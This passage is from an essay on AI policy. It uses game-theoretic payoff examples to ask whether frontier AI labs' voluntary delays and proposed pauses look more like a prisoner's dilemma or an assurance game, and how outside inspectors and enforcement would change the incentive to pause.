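These delays are better evidence than statements, because a company gives something up when it delays. They show that neither company always trains as fast as it can while its rivals keep going. But a lab may delay to secure its own systems or protect its reputation, and a delay of a few weeks doesn't show what it would do if everyone else paused for a long time.

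The difference between what Anthropic does alone and what it wants the law to require reveals a little more about its preferences. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, Amodei said that Anthropic would try waiting 14 days after training a frontier model before using it to help improve the next one. His proposals to Congress include a wait of 60 to 90 days for everybody, according to *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026). Anthropic would apparently accept about five times as much delay if its rivals had to accept it too. This rules out the possibility that Anthropic simply wants to go as fast as possible, but it fits both a prisoner's dilemma and an assurance game, because a lab in either would prefer a binding rule for all to an unrestrained race.

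A lab's competitive position also affects whether it wants a pause. Karpf (2026) points out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Amodei's company is currently winning the race. A pause that froze everyone's position would suit the leader better than its rivals. A lab in fourth place might prefer the race to a joint pause, in which case it would not be in a prisoner's dilemma.

How a lab responds to proposals to inspect it would be more revealing. A lab in an assurance game doesn't plan to cheat, so it has little reason to resist inspectors except to protect its secrets and avoid expense. A lab in a prisoner's dilemma would want strict inspection of its rivals and loose inspection of itself. The New York legislator Alex Bores has accused OpenAI of trying to weaken or defeat state proposals for mandatory outside audits. If he is right, that counts against the assurance game, though a company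 can also oppose an audit law because it is badly drafted.

Accepting inspection doesn't prove good faith either. Sacks objects that big labs can absorb the costs of Amodei's plan but makers of small models can't. A leading lab might therefore welcome inspectors because they keep competitors out.

The most direct evidence would come from what labs do when they know a rival has stopped. If several labs paused and the rest sped up to win the paused labs' customers, that would point to a prisoner's dilemma. If the rest also slowed down, that would point to an assurance game, unless they slowed because they were short of computing power or feared new laws. So far the delays have been too short and too few to test this.

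### What inspectors would change

In an assurance game, inspectors only need to reassure each lab that the others have paused. Suppose you run a lab and think there is a 40% chance that your one rival has paused. With the two-neighbour payoffs, pausing is worth 1.2 to you and continuing is worth 1.4, so you continue. Then an inspector who would catch a cheating lab 80% of the time visits your rival and finds nothing. The chance that your rival has paused rises to 77%. Pausing is now worth 2.3 and continuing 1.8, so you pause. With these numbers, even an inspector who would catch a cheating lab just over a third of the time would be enough to change your decision.

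In a prisoner's dilemma, the same report would make no difference, because continuing would still be worth 1 more than pausing, however sure you were about your rival. An inspector would help only if cheating had consequences, such as a fine or the end of the agreement.

Suppose the only penalty for cheating is that your rival resumes work as soon as it catches you. Over a six-month pause, you would average 3 by keeping the agreement. If you cheated and were caught after one month, you would get the cheater's 4 for one month and the race's 1 for five, an average of 1.5. If you were caught after five months, you would average 3.5, so you would do better by cheating. With these payoffs, the inspector has to catch you within four months. In reality, the inspector might have to be much faster, because a lab could use a month of secret work to gain a lead that its rivals never closed.

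The size of the slowdown also matters. Amodei argues that going from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" would give up little strategic advantage while greatly improving safety. Suppose that in the assurance game each lab gets 2.5 if both slow modestly, compared with 3 if both pause fully, and that a lab gets 0.8 if it slows alone, compared with 0 if it pauses alone. A lab should then slow down if it thinks its rival is more than 29% likely to do the same, compared with 50% for a full pause, so weaker verification would be enough.

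Amodei recognises that this becomes harder across borders. In his September essay he wrote that companies in democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over Chinese projects. If that lead were six months, American labs could pause for five without being overtaken, even if nobody in China cooperated, but they would still have to trust one another. A longer pause would need China's agreement and a way to check that China was complying.

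In an assurance game, inspectors with no power to punish could be enough to sustain restraint, but in a prisoner's dilemma somebody would have to act on what they found. The September accord relies on the labs to police themselves, and VandeHei and Allen reported no new laws and no real enforcement as of 2 December.
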